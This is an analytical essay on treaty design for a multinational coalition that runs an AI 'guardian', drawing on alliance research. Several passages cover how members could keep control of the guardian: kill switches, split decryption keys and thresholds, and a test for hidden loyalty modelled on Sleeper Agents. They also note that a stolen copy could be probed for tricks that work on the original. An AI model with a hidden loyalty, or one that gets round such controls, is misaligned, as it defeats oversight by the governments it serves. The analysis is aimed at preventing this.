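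On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty to report and set no starting date. The government also plans a regulator that can punish companies, and according to HeadTopics, firms that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

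A coalition could borrow that last idea and treat a member that admits a mistake quickly better than one that hides it. Its treaty should also count the reporting deadline from when anyone on the project first records an incident, because the host could postpone a deadline that ran from confirmation by delaying the confirmation. Each member government would need an office that receives these warnings at any hour. Sending the guardian's logs to every member automatically would be better still, because nobody would have to rely on being told.

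### Signs and replies

Few signs that a member is redirecting the guardian would be conclusive. The table lists the most likely signs, each with a first response that would do little harm if the suspicion proved wrong.

| What partners might notice | What it could mean | First reply |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff lose access to buildings or logs | The host is preparing a seizure | Pause the guardian for a day and demand access |
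| The contractor refuses to discuss an order from its own government | The company answers to one member | Freeze all changes to the model and bring in a second company |
| The guardian is lenient towards one member's projects | A hidden loyalty, or a flaw in training | Give an independent team the weights and training data |
| A data centre uses more power than its reported work needs | A secret copy or secret tasks | Inspect the site and count the chips |
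| Reports arrive later or contain less | The host is withholding information | Collect the logs at the source |

Partners could test whether the guardian is lenient towards its host state by giving it 400 invented reports of suspicious data centres, half set in the host state and half elsewhere, with otherwise identical evidence. If it recommended action in 60 per cent of the host's cases and 80 per cent of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Equal rates would be less informative, because a hidden loyalty, like the hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, might appear only under conditions the testers hadn't thought of.

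If the first reply fails, partners can refuse to supply their pieces of the weights the next time the guardian needs them, or use the kill switches together. Founding members in the chip supply chain could stop supplying and servicing chipmaking machines, but a guardian can run for years on the chips it already has. Partners could also warn outsiders, who might attack or prepare their own defences. That threat might restrain the host, but it could also start the war the guardian was meant to prevent.

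Governments would find it hard to agree on any of this during a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends writing response plans beforehand for stolen weights and for "internal power grabs", and keeping the team that estimates the risks separate from the people who manage them. In a coalition, the two groups would also have to come from different countries. If the host's officials staffed the team and wrote the response plan for a power grab, the member most likely to attempt one would know in advance how its partners would respond.

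## Managing allies' fears of entrapment and abandonment

Even if no member takes over the guardian, members may disagree about when to use it. Each may worry that the others will drag it into a conflict it did not choose, which scholars call entrapment, or leave it without help when it needs the guardian most, which they call abandonment.

### Snyder's dilemma

Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, explained why a state that reduces one of these fears usually increases the other. If a state backs its ally firmly, the ally has less reason to desert it. But an ally that is sure of support may take more risks, and the state may have to fight a war that the ally started. If the state keeps its distance, it is less likely to be dragged into a war, but the ally may make other arrangements for its security or refuse to help in return.

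The crisis of July 1914 shows both sides of the dilemma. Germany feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally among the great powers, and promised to support it against Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and within a week Germany was fighting Russia, France and Britain. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had avoided promising to fight for France and Russia, partly to keep from encouraging them, which let German leaders hope that Britain would stay out. Historians still disagree about whether Grey could have prevented the war by taking a clear position either way.

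Grey's difficulty was that allies and enemies hear the same promises. A vague commitment gives a state more influence over its ally, which cannot take support for granted, but a firm one is better at deterring an enemy. Snyder says a state has to balance restraining its ally, keeping the ally's friendship, deterring the opponent and not provoking it.

Glenn Snyder's "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984) argues that the dilemma between abandonment and entrapment was milder during the Cold War. Western Europe had nowhere else to go, and the United States would have wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Europe even without a treaty. The coalition's smaller members would also have nowhere else to go, but the host state might not need them once the guardian was working.

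### Why a guardian makes both fears worse

Weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment and stronger ones about entrapment, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain in a review of the research. Smaller members of a coalition guardian would have good reason to worry about both.

Allies could be entrapped in a conflict because the guardian may act before their governments have conferred. An army takes days to assemble, and allies can use the time to object, but a cyberattack on a data centre might be over in minutes. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that none of the Cold War's many proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide, and partly to the superpowers' loose control over the forces they backed, which made it easier to stop a fight from spreading. They doubt that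 either protection will last if AI systems make more of the decisions.

Members would also find it hard to stay out of a conflict when part of the guardian runs on their soil. For *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Preble, Grieco and Ashford surveyed foreign policy specialists in 26 countries that are allies or close partners of the United States. Only 19 per cent expected their country to join in direct combat, and 24 per cent expected it to let American forces launch lethal strikes from its bases. The sample is not representative, because the researchers found respondents through colleagues' contacts. Still, a founder that housed 6 per cent of the guardian's computers would be providing something very like a base for strikes, which most of these specialists did not expect their governments to do.

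Abandonment would also be worse than in an ordinary alliance. A country that loses its ally's tanks can buy others, but a member that lost the guardian's protection could not get it from anyone else and would still have to obey the ban.

### A crisis over an outsider's data centres

Suppose the coalition has the nine founders discussed above, and six of them, including the host state, must approve any use of force. The host believes there is a 10 per cent chance that an outsider's data centres will produce a catastrophically dangerous system, and it wants the guardian to disable them. Two members that trade heavily with the outsider put the chance at 2 per cent and object. A third, the exposed member, agrees with the host's estimate but lies within range of the outsider's missiles and would probably be the target of retaliation.

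Suppose that each member would lose 100 in a catastrophe and that the guardian's attack would succeed. The attack would cause the host a loss of 2 through diplomatic and economic damage, and each objector would lose 5 in trade. The exposed member would face a 30 per cent chance of retaliation, in which it would lose 20 if the others defended it and 60 if they did not. The numbers are invented, but they show how reasonable governments can disagree.

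| | Main options | Expected loss if the guardian acts | Expected loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Call a vote, gather more evidence, or protect the exposed member first | 2 | 10 |
| Each objector | Vote no, keep its own data centres out of the attack, or try to pause the guardian | 5 | 2 |
| Exposed member | Vote no, or vote yes in return for protection | 6 if defended, 18 if not | 10 |

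The exposed member should support the attack only if it thinks the chance of being left undefended is below one in three. In Snyder's account, a state escapes one fear by accepting more of the other, but here entrapment is so alarming because the member fears abandonment.

Voting no might not protect the exposed member. If it sides with the two objectors, the other six founders can still approve the attack, and the outsider may retaliate against the nearest data centre regardless of how the host country voted. The exposed member might therefore vote yes, hoping the others will feel obliged to defend it. A large majority would then be poor evidence that members thought the attack was wise.

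The objectors have no troops to withhold. Under the pause rule suggested above, stopping the guardian for more than a day takes four members, and the objectors and the exposed member make only three. A pause would also switch off the guardian's protection of all nine members while the outsider was on alert. And if the outsider's system later caused a disaster, people would blame the governments that had stopped the guardian.

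The host may do best to protect the exposed member before calling the vote. If air defences halved the chance of successful retaliation to 15 per cent, the exposed member's expected loss would be at most 9, even if the others then abandoned it. It would have reason to vote yes, though the host might have to wait several weeks for the defences to be ready.

Officials in the host state might argue against backing down because it would make the coalition look unreliable. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that whether it would depends on what the other allies fear. If they fear escalation more than disloyalty, they may welcome a decision not to fight. The two objectors probably would, but a member counting on the guardian to protect it from the same outsider would be less likely to.

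### How often allies drag each other into war

Research on the United States suggests that entrapment is rare, at least for the strongest ally. According to Jennifer Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examined all 188 militarised disputes involving the United States from 1948 to 2010. Only 18 of them showed any sign that an alliance had drawn the country in. These belonged to five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, Washington had other motives, limited its help or was held back by its allies.

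Beckley also found at least four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment, held an ally back from attacking, or both. He thinks American leaders avoided entrapment by writing loopholes into treaties, ignoring burdensome promises and having many allies who wanted different things.

Tongfi Kim, whose definition Beckley follows, uses "entrapment" only for cases in which an ally's aggressive behaviour drags a state into war. "Entanglement" is the wider term for any case in which an alliance pulls a state into a conflict. Kim's 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*, concludes that entrapment is rare. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* agrees that scholars have found no case in which the United States was entrapped in this narrow sense, but concludes that entanglement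 contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

Lind objects that Beckley's test misses wars that leaders fought to look reliable. American officials argued for defending South Korea in 1950 partly because they feared losing the confidence of NATO and Japan, yet Beckley does not count Korea as entanglement. She would also re-examine the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. The eighteen disputes are under 10 per cent of the 188, but they include Vietnam, and adding her cases would include the moments when the superpowers came closest to nuclear war. She also notes a bias in the other direction, because Beckley studied only disputes that the United States joined and so left out wars in which an ally fought and Washington stayed away.

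The larger problem for a guardian is that all this evidence concerns the United States, the state most able to refuse its allies. The United States would probably be the host, and members such as the Netherlands or South Korea would have to worry about being drawn into its conflicts. Beckley observes that American officials often led the push for intervention and cajoled reluctant allies into joining. His findings should therefore reassure Washington more than the other eight founders.

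### How often allies keep their promises

Early studies found that states joined their allies in war in only about a quarter of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this was an unfair measure of reliability, because many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some do not require anyone to fight. After checking what each treaty required, they found that states had kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

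Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the same approach to 2003, and the rate fell to 50 per cent. For defence pacts alone it was 41 per cent.

The difference comes mainly from the years since 1945. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, counts 59 tests of an alliance before 1945 in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data and 43 afterwards. By her figures, states kept their defence pact promises in 61 per cent of the earlier tests and 14 per cent of the later ones, which is consistent with 36 promises kept out of 59 and 6 out of 43.

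Storm doubts that alliances became so much less reliable after 1945. Researchers can test an alliance's reliability only when a member is in a war between states, and a strong alliance may prevent such a war. Wars tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active since. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data also count an ally as having fought only if it lost at least 100 people in battle or contributed at least 1,000 troops, so weapons, money and warnings do not count.

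Storm finds five tests of American defence commitments in the data after 1945, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record all five as failures. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, in which China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The American navy escorted supply ships towards the islands, and Taiwan kept the islands. By contrast, The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* argues that Washington had kept its promise to Taiwan vague to avoid being dragged into a war that Taiwan started, but was drawn into the 1958 crisis anyway.

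A newer study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimates that states honored about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability since 1945, especially in alliances with several members, but attributes the decline to a few closely related cases. Using this estimate, the exposed member in the crisis would put the chance of abandonment at one in three and be almost exactly undecided.

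These rates are only a rough guide to how a guardian's members would behave. A guardian needs no troops, so its members should find promises easier to keep, but the host could break one by leaving the guardian switched off. Choosing democracies as members may not prevent this. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports that reliability depends on states' strategic situation and their opportunities to break a promise, rather than on how they are governed.

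### When the help stops

The United States abruptly suspended military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, after President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky at the White House on 28 February. By 5 March it had also paused intelligence sharing. An American satellite company cut Ukraine off from images supplied through a US government programme. Washington restored the aid and intelligence on 11 March, when Ukrainian negotiators accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the suspension, Russian troops recaptured much of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, though their advance had other causes too.

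The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, so this would not count as a broken promise in any of the studies above. It still shows why members might fear depending on a guardian. Ukraine kept its American rocket launchers but lost some of the information it used to aim them. Washington could cut off that information within hours and restore it as soon as Ukraine agreed to its terms. A guardian's protection would consist entirely of this kind of service, and the host could threaten to interrupt it whenever members disagreed about something else.

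Allies have begun to discuss their dependence on American AI in similar terms. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that his country was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. Canada's October proposal for coalitions to build AI together partly responds to risks like Washington's June order to Anthropic, which also cut off customers in allied countries. The fear of entrapment is also present, since almost two-thirds of the specialists surveyed by Preble and colleagues said being allied with the United States made it harder to do business with China.

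### Four remedies

Leppo argues in *Crafting Commitment* that states drafting alliance treaties manage fears of entrapment and abandonment by adjusting how precisely they word their obligations and how closely they integrate their armed forces. He also surveyed South Koreans and found that an unreliable partner made them want less integration. Members of a guardian coalition would have little room to integrate less, because one system protects them all, so they would need other remedies.

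| Remedy | Fear of entrapment | Fear of abandonment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Lower, if outsiders believe them | Higher, if they cover defence | The outsider can see who stands apart and who does not |
| Consent before offensive action | Lower | Little changed | The guardian acts less often when it should |
| National reserve capability | Somewhat lower | Lower | Harder to inspect, and expensive |
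| Consultation deadlines | Lower | Little changed | More time for leaks |

An opt-out lets a member stay in the coalition but take no part in an operation. Greece did something like this in 1999, when it let NATO's decision to bomb Yugoslavia go through but sent no aircraft. The two objectors in the crisis could keep their data centres out of the operation. The outsider would have to believe them, so the coalition would need to show which sites took part. The outsider would then also know which sites to hit.

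Opt-outs from defence are more dangerous. If members could decline to protect an exposed ally, that ally would be more likely to be abandoned. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin defends a middle position on whether allies may ever break a duty of collective defence. A guardian's treaty could be simpler and let members stay out of attacks but require them to defend any member attacked in retaliation.

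Requiring consent before offensive action would restrain the host more directly, and Beckley's four cases suggest that allies can be useful when they say no. The coalition might also require the consent of whichever member was most exposed. Under the earlier assumption that each founder has a 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified use of force, this would raise the guardian's failure rate from about 25 to 38 per cent. The outsider would also know whom to threaten, since frightening that one government would be enough to stop the guardian. Protecting the exposed member beforehand, as in the crisis, seems better than giving it a veto.

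A national reserve is AI that a member controls and can use if the guardian's help stops. The closest precedent is France's nuclear force. In 1961 President de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and he kept building French bombs. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's joint military command, partly because he feared being dragged into American wars elsewhere, but France remained in the alliance. American officials disliked small national nuclear forces, which they saw as dangerous and not very credible.

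A coalition whose purpose is to stop others from building powerful AI could not let each member keep its own guardian, but members could keep models below the training limit, their own satellites and enough chips to run cyberdefences. These would probably not hold out for long against a much stronger AI, but they might not have to, since Ukraine's pause lasted about a week and Anthropic's foreign customers waited less than three. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 embargo, requires its members to hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A guardian's treaty could similarly require every member to be able to run its essential defences alone for 90 days. A member with such a reserve could also refuse the host's demands more easily, though the others would have to check that it was not hiding a larger project.

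Consultation deadlines would make the guardian wait while governments confer. Such delays were valuable during the Cold War because people needed time to rule out false alarms. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. The length of the delay should depend on the action. A guardian has to block a cyberattack on a member at once, but training a banned system takes months, so waiting 72 hours before disabling a data centre would seldom matter. The main risk of waiting is that one of nine governments would leak the plan and give the outsider time to move its model weights.

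The treaty would also have to specify what happens when a government does not answer. Suppose each of the other eight founders has a 15 per cent chance of missing a six-hour deadline. If silence counts as refusal, the guardian would fail to act in about 39 per cent of justified cases. If silence counts as consent, it would fail to act in about 23 per cent, but the host would have a reason to call votes when its partners are less likely to answer, such as on their public holidays. A longer deadline for attacks would make this choice matter less, and a member could name a deputy in advance to answer if its leader cannot be reached.

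## Planning for a member's departure

A government that keeps losing votes over the guardian, or that stops trusting the host, may decide to leave. A country leaving an ordinary alliance takes its soldiers home, but a member leaving a coalition guardian could take a piece of the key, engineers who know how the system works, one of its data centers and perhaps a copy of the weights. Forethought's draft treaty has no clauses on withdrawal or expulsion. Founders would find those clauses much easier to agree on before anyone wanted to use them.

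### How often members leave

Governments threaten to leave international organisations far more often than they leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. About half of the countries that do leave come back later. A country that leaves is typically losing power or has drifted away from what the other members want, and is using the threat to bargain.

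An organisation usually survives one departure, but the risk of collapse rises when a founder leaves, and at the start nearly all the members with real influence over a guardian would be founders. A powerful member's departure can also lead others to leave. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. However, members leaving these organisations take no weapons with them, since the organisations deal with matters such as whaling, timber and postal rates.

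Military alliances break more often. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, tracked 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 of them, about a third, a member broke a main term or left early. In another 75, the partners replaced the alliance with one that had different obligations. The risk of an early end, by either route, was 88 per cent higher once a member's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth since signing. A working guardian would probably change its host's power by much more than that.

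Leeds and Savun also report results relevant to drafting the treaty. Alliances that also covered matters such as trade were 62 per cent less likely to end in a broken promise, and those with a fixed term or a termination clause were far more likely to end in renegotiation. Leeds and Savun expected joint bases and commands to hold partners together, but alliances with more of them ended in broken promises more often, a result they could not clearly explain. A guardian would bind its members more tightly than any joint command, so this is a reason not to rely on integration alone. Their data exclude alliances of three or more countries, which can survive one member's departure.

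### Notice

Most international organisations make a departing member wait six months to a year, but Intelsat required only three months. The government in Taiwan, for example, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and its membership ended on 10 December, according to a United Nations treaty record. A departing member lost its votes on the day its notice arrived, under Intelsat's permanent agreement, which JAXA, Japan's space agency, reproduces.

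Three months' notice was enough for a satellite company. With a guardian, a notice period gives the coalition time to secure the system, but it also gives the departing member time to copy files. As soon as notice arrives, the coalition could cut off the member's staff from the weights and suspend its votes, while holding it to its duties until the period ends. The coalition should be able to reverse both steps, because a government that gave notice only to bargain may want to change its mind. If giving notice permanently ended membership, some governments that only meant to threaten would end up leaving.

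North Korea showed how a state can abuse a notice clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it that June with one day left. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. Other governments never agreed on whether this was lawful. The chairman of the next treaty meeting kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the meeting would not have to decide whether the country was still a member.

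By the time North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it had a reactor and enough spent fuel for several bombs. The Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving, but North Korea had already tested two bombs. A guardian's treaty should require a member that takes back its notice of withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again. It should also keep the rules on model weights, chips and training in force for former members, since a member leaving in bad faith would want to escape them.

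### Counting the keys

If a founder leaves, Forethought's rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock the weights could still require six to agree, or it could require two-thirds of those who remain.

Suppose each founder holds one piece of the split key, and founders that leave refuse to supply theirs. Suppose also that each remaining founder independently refuses one justified request in five, and that the United States has no extra veto.

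| Founders remaining | Pieces to unlock, if always six | Justified requests that fail | Pieces to unlock, if two-thirds of those remaining | Justified requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 9% | 6 | 9% |
| 8 | 6 | 20% | 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 6 | 42% | 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 6 | 74% | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | All | 4 | 26% |

If the coalition always needs six pieces, three departures give every remaining founder a veto, and a fourth locks the guardian. Four unhappy founders could also block it by staying and refusing, but leaving would make the block permanent.

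The two-thirds rule keeps the guardian usable but makes it easier to misuse. If each leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses, as in the earlier model, the chance that enough of them would conspire is about 0.3 per cent when six of nine must agree and 1.7 per cent when four of six must.

If the United States, as host, left the coalition, the other eight members would be one piece short under the twelve-piece scheme described earlier. The coalition could deposit a spare piece with a neutral country, which would hand it over if the host gave notice. But a host that wanted to keep the guardian would probably not give notice. It would already have half the computers and most of the developers, so its departure would be hard to distinguish from a seizure.

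### Changing the locks

The members cannot lower the number of key pieces needed from six to four by vote alone, because the existing pieces work only six at a time. The project has to make a new key, encrypt the weights again and issue new pieces that work four at a time. To do this, it first needs the cooperation of six holders of the old pieces.

The treaty should therefore require a departing member to supply its piece of the key one last time, and the project should change the key when the member gives notice rather than when the notice period ends. If four founders left together and refused to supply their pieces, the other five could not change anything. A guardian already running would continue until somebody had to restart it.

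A new key also does not protect encrypted files that someone copied earlier. The old pieces still open those copies, so any six of the nine original holders could unlock them years later. The old key becomes unusable only if at least four of those holders destroy every copy of their pieces, and none of them can prove they have done so.

After each exit the project would also have to replace the kill-switch codes, the permission codes that keep the chips running, and every password the departing member's staff used. It would need to change how the guardian searches, because a former member would know what heat from a roof attracts attention and how sure the guardian must be before it acts. The former member could sell that knowledge to the country with the dam.

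None of this helps if the departing member already has an unlocked copy. A member that hosted some of the computers may have taken one while the guardian was running there, and it would then need no pieces, votes or consent from anyone. The copy would fall behind as the coalition improved the original, but it would still be valuable, because the former member could attack it repeatedly in private until it found a trick that also worked on the real guardian.

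Inspectors cannot confirm that a departing member has deleted every copy of the AI, so the coalition would do better to count the member's chips. The danger from a stolen copy grows with the computing power available to run it. Inspectors could not be sure of finding every hidden site, but a member that agreed to declare its large data centres would at least have to run its copy in secret and on a smaller scale.

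It is even harder to stop a departing member from using what its engineers have learned. William Penney, who led the work on Britain's first atomic bomb, had worked at Los Alamos during the war. A coalition could offer the departing member's engineers jobs and residence in the remaining countries, though their government would call this poaching. It could also divide the work from the start so that few people understood the whole system, which would slow development somewhat.

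### Computers, machines and money

France's break with NATO's military command in 1966 is the best precedent for removing equipment from a departing member's territory. On 7 March, in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, President de Gaulle announced that France would end the permanent presence of allied forces on its soil. He set a deadline of 1 April 1967. Johnson asked for two years, and de Gaulle refused. France told Washington in a note to stop arguing about legal technicalities, according to *Formally Rejected* (1966), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The Americans left by the deadline. The two governments did not settle the bill until December 1974, when Washington accepted $100 million.

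The Americans had agreements with France about their bases there, but France controlled the ground. A smaller founder that left would likewise control the project's computers on its soil. The treaty could set a price in advance for the coalition to buy out the leaver's investment and remove the chips, but the coalition should not depend on the leaver's cooperation. If the chips stop working without fresh permission from the founders, the leaver would gain little by keeping the building.

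Departing members should also pay for what they have already approved. An Intelsat member that gave notice of withdrawal still owed its share of capital for contracts the organisation had authorised before the notice. Without such a clause, members might approve an expensive training run and leave before paying for it.

A member's departure could disrupt supplies to both sides. Under Forethought's draft, only members have the right to buy frontier chips, so a departing state would lose that right. If the Netherlands left, the coalition would lose the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and sends engineers to service them. Because each side could hurt the other badly, they would probably keep trading. A clause that kept chips, machines and servicing available for two or three years would stop either side from using the first weeks after notice to extract concessions.

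### Ally or outsider

Although France was leaving NATO's command, de Gaulle promised to fight beside any ally that suffered "unprovoked aggression". French troops in Germany left the command by 1 July 1966, according to EBSCO. CVCE, a research centre on European integration, records that France and West Germany agreed in December on terms for keeping the 60,000 troops there. French and NATO generals did not reach their own agreement until August 1967, so for more than a year France had a duty to help but no settled plan for doing it. The Americans meanwhile withdrew the nuclear warheads they had held for French units in Germany.

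If the treaty did not specify how former members would be treated, a country that left would not know whether the guardian would still block a cyberattack on its power stations. Forethought's plan might treat it as a country "in good standing". But deciding who is in good standing takes a two-thirds vote, so the country's safety would depend on the governments it had just quarrelled with. It would be fairer to let any former member that respects the ban keep that status automatically, and this would remove one reason to take a copy of the guardian as insurance.

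Britain's experience with Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, shows that even a former member on friendly terms may find this status unattractive. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion, and British firms had built important parts, including some of the encryption. After the Brexit vote, the EU applied rules that Britain had helped to make, under which Britain could negotiate for access to the encrypted signal but could not take part in designing its security. In November 2018 Theresa May, the prime minister, gave up on using the signal for defence, saying that British forces could not depend on a system Britain could not be sure of. The government studied building its own, at an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020. A former member would have the same worry about protection from a guardian it could no longer inspect, and the ban would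 forbid it to build a replacement.

The guardian may also have installed software in the departing country's power grid and military networks to defend them. After the country leaves, that software could be used to break into those systems. The country should be able to remove it, with its own engineers supervising, before the notice period ends.

### Expulsion

Expelling a member raises the same questions, with less time to answer them and less goodwill. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a partner with 100 aircraft on order, from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system, the S-400, and US officials feared that its radar would gather data on the jet. In June the Pentagon gave Turkey until the end of July to abandon the purchase. Parts of the system arrived on 12 July, and the White House announced the removal five days later.

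The Americans could act quickly because the jets they had built for Turkey were still in the United States, and the US Air Force later bought them. Turkish firms made more than 900 parts for the programme. The Pentagon estimated that moving this work elsewhere would cost over $500 million, and it was still buying Turkish parts long after its own deadline for stopping. Turkey remained in NATO, whose treaty has no expulsion clause. So an alliance can survive expelling a member from a highly secret project, but Turkey had no working jet at home. If a coalition expelled a difficult member that held a copy of the weights, that member would become a rival with its own guardian.

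*Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) lists voluntary withdrawal, default, suspension and expulsion as separate questions for Intelsat's negotiators. Under the final text, the assembly of member governments could find, after hearing a member's side, that the member had broken its obligations, and declare it "deemed to have withdrawn" that same day. A national telecoms operator that missed a payment had three months to pay before it lost its rights, and another three before it risked expulsion. While suspended, it still had all of a member's obligations.

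A guardian could use suspension instead of expulsion in most cases, and its founders should be wary of combining easy expulsion with a two-thirds rule. Suppose six of nine founders can expel the other three. Four of the remaining six can then expel two, three of the last four can expel one, and two of the last three can expel another. After four rounds, two governments control a guardian that once required six. It would probably never go that far, because some of the governments voting for each expulsion might be expelled next, but even the first round lowers the number of pieces needed from six to four.

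One way to prevent this is to lower the number of pieces required after a voluntary exit but never after an expulsion. If six founders expelled three others, each of the six would then have a veto, so they would have little to gain. The drawback is that a justified expulsion would also make the guardian slower until the coalition found a new member. The majority might also try to bully an unwanted partner into resigning, so it would be sensible to require at least five pieces however members leave.

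### Easy exit or hard exit

An easy exit makes joining safer for a smaller founder and lets it threaten to leave. Such threats sometimes work. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, then won better terms and stayed. New Zealand could not expect the same result from threatening to leave the coalition, though the Netherlands might. A hard exit protects the other members against one that joins to learn and then leaves, but a government that knows it can never leave may refuse to join, or may stay and obstruct.

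Damage to its reputation would do little to stop a member from leaving. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* covers 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty that the others kept. The remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the leaver over the next seven years, but countries outside the treaty did not cut back in this way. After France announced in 1966 that it would leave NATO's integrated command, the Soviet ambassador said that Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. A guardian's rivals would surely court a leaver too, and a government that expected to gain a guardian of its own would accept a much larger penalty than 7.9 per cent.

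Departures can make it easier for the guardian to use force, so outsiders should be wary of them even though a divided coalition might look weaker. Suppose two of the nine founders object to every use of force, so that the host needs approval from six of the other seven. If each of those seven refuses one justified request in five, the guardian gets approval 58 per cent of the time. If the objectors leave and the threshold falls to five of seven, it gets approval 85 per cent of the time. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that leavers are usually outliers and that the remaining members may find it easier to agree. This can be an opportunity for an organisation that sets standards, but a country on the guardian's list of suspects loses the two members that always opposed using force against it. Easy exit also puts more copies of the weights at risk, and each copy is another system that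 could threaten outsiders.

The most reasonable compromise is to let members give up their vote easily while making the ban hard to escape. A member could leave the council on six months' notice, as France left NATO's military command, and keep the guardian's protection as long as it let inspectors in and trained nothing above the limit. The MIRI team's treaty is stricter, since it includes a year of neutralising chips, but it too permits leaving and forbids racing. The coalition should also tell outsiders about every departure and every change in the number of pieces. A country that accepted the guardian because six governments had to consent would have a fair complaint if it later learned that four were enough.
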